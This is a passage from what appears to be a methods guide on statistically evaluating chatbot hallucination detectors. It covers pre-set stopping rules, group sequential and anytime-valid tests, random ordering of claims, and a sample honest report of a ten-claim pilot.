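A team can also stop testing as soon as the result is clear, but it has to set the stopping rule in advance. Suppose a team plans to test 299 claims to show that a chatbot's hallucination rate is below 1%, finds one hallucination, and then decides to continue to 473 claims. A chatbot with a true rate of exactly 1% would pass either test alone about 5% of the time, but would pass 7.6% of the time if the team allowed this extension.

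Checking the results repeatedly makes false positives more likely when comparing detectors. If an evaluator checks for a significant difference after each fifth of the data and stops at the first *p* below 0.05, two equally good detectors will appear significantly different about 14% of the time.

Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, recommend group sequential tests, which medical researchers use in clinical trials. The evaluator decides in advance how many times to check the results, and each check uses a p-value threshold stricter than the usual 0.05. In the version they used, the threshold is the same at every check. It is about 0.016 for five checks, which keeps the overall chance of a false positive at 5%. With this method, the comparison that needed 460 claims could need up to about 570, but it may end much sooner if the difference is large.

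Arviv and colleagues tried this on 1,000 pairs of models that answer questions about images. When the models differed by more than 2 points, the test usually skipped at least 60% of the questions. When they differed by less than 1.2 points, it typically needed the whole benchmark. A team running an evaluation could also stop when a useful difference becomes unlikely, or when the interval is narrow enough for its decision. Arviv and colleagues suggest the method for human labelling too, but their experiments used automatic scores.

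*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) explains that "anytime-valid" tests limit false positives no matter when the evaluator chooses to stop. This flexibility can increase the number of questions required. In *Resolution Diagnostics*, the increase on MMLU-Pro was a factor of 2.15. A few planned checks are therefore probably better for a team with little money for labels.

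The claims must also be in random order, as *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) points out. If the labellers begin with famous people, the test could stop before it reaches the obscure ones. Claims from the same answer should stay together, because the standard version of the test assumes independent observations.

Even with these methods, ten claims are too few to judge a detector. A team that can test only ten can still publish them as a pilot, with the questions, answers, labels and scores. Other evaluators could look for the same bugs or add the claims to a larger set.

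### Reporting ten claims honestly

"The detector achieved an AUROC of 0.88 and a recall of 80%" would be an accurate description of the ten-claim example, but readers would probably take it as a measure of how well the detector works. If the evaluator tried only one detector and fixed the threshold beforehand, an honest report could read:

> This was a pilot with ten handwritten probes and one chatbot. One person chose a claim from each answer and checked it. Five claims were fabricated and five were supported. Nobody rechecked these labels. The detector's AUROC was 0.88, with a 95% interval from about 0.61 to 1. At a threshold of 0.5, fixed in advance, it flagged four of the five fabricated claims (interval 38% to 96%) and one of the five supported claims (4% to 62%). These intervals don't account for labelling errors or for the choice of probes, which were not a random sample of users'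 questions. The results suggest that the detector may rank claims better than chance, but they don't show how accurate it is or whether it is ready for use. The probes, answers, labels and scores accompany this report.
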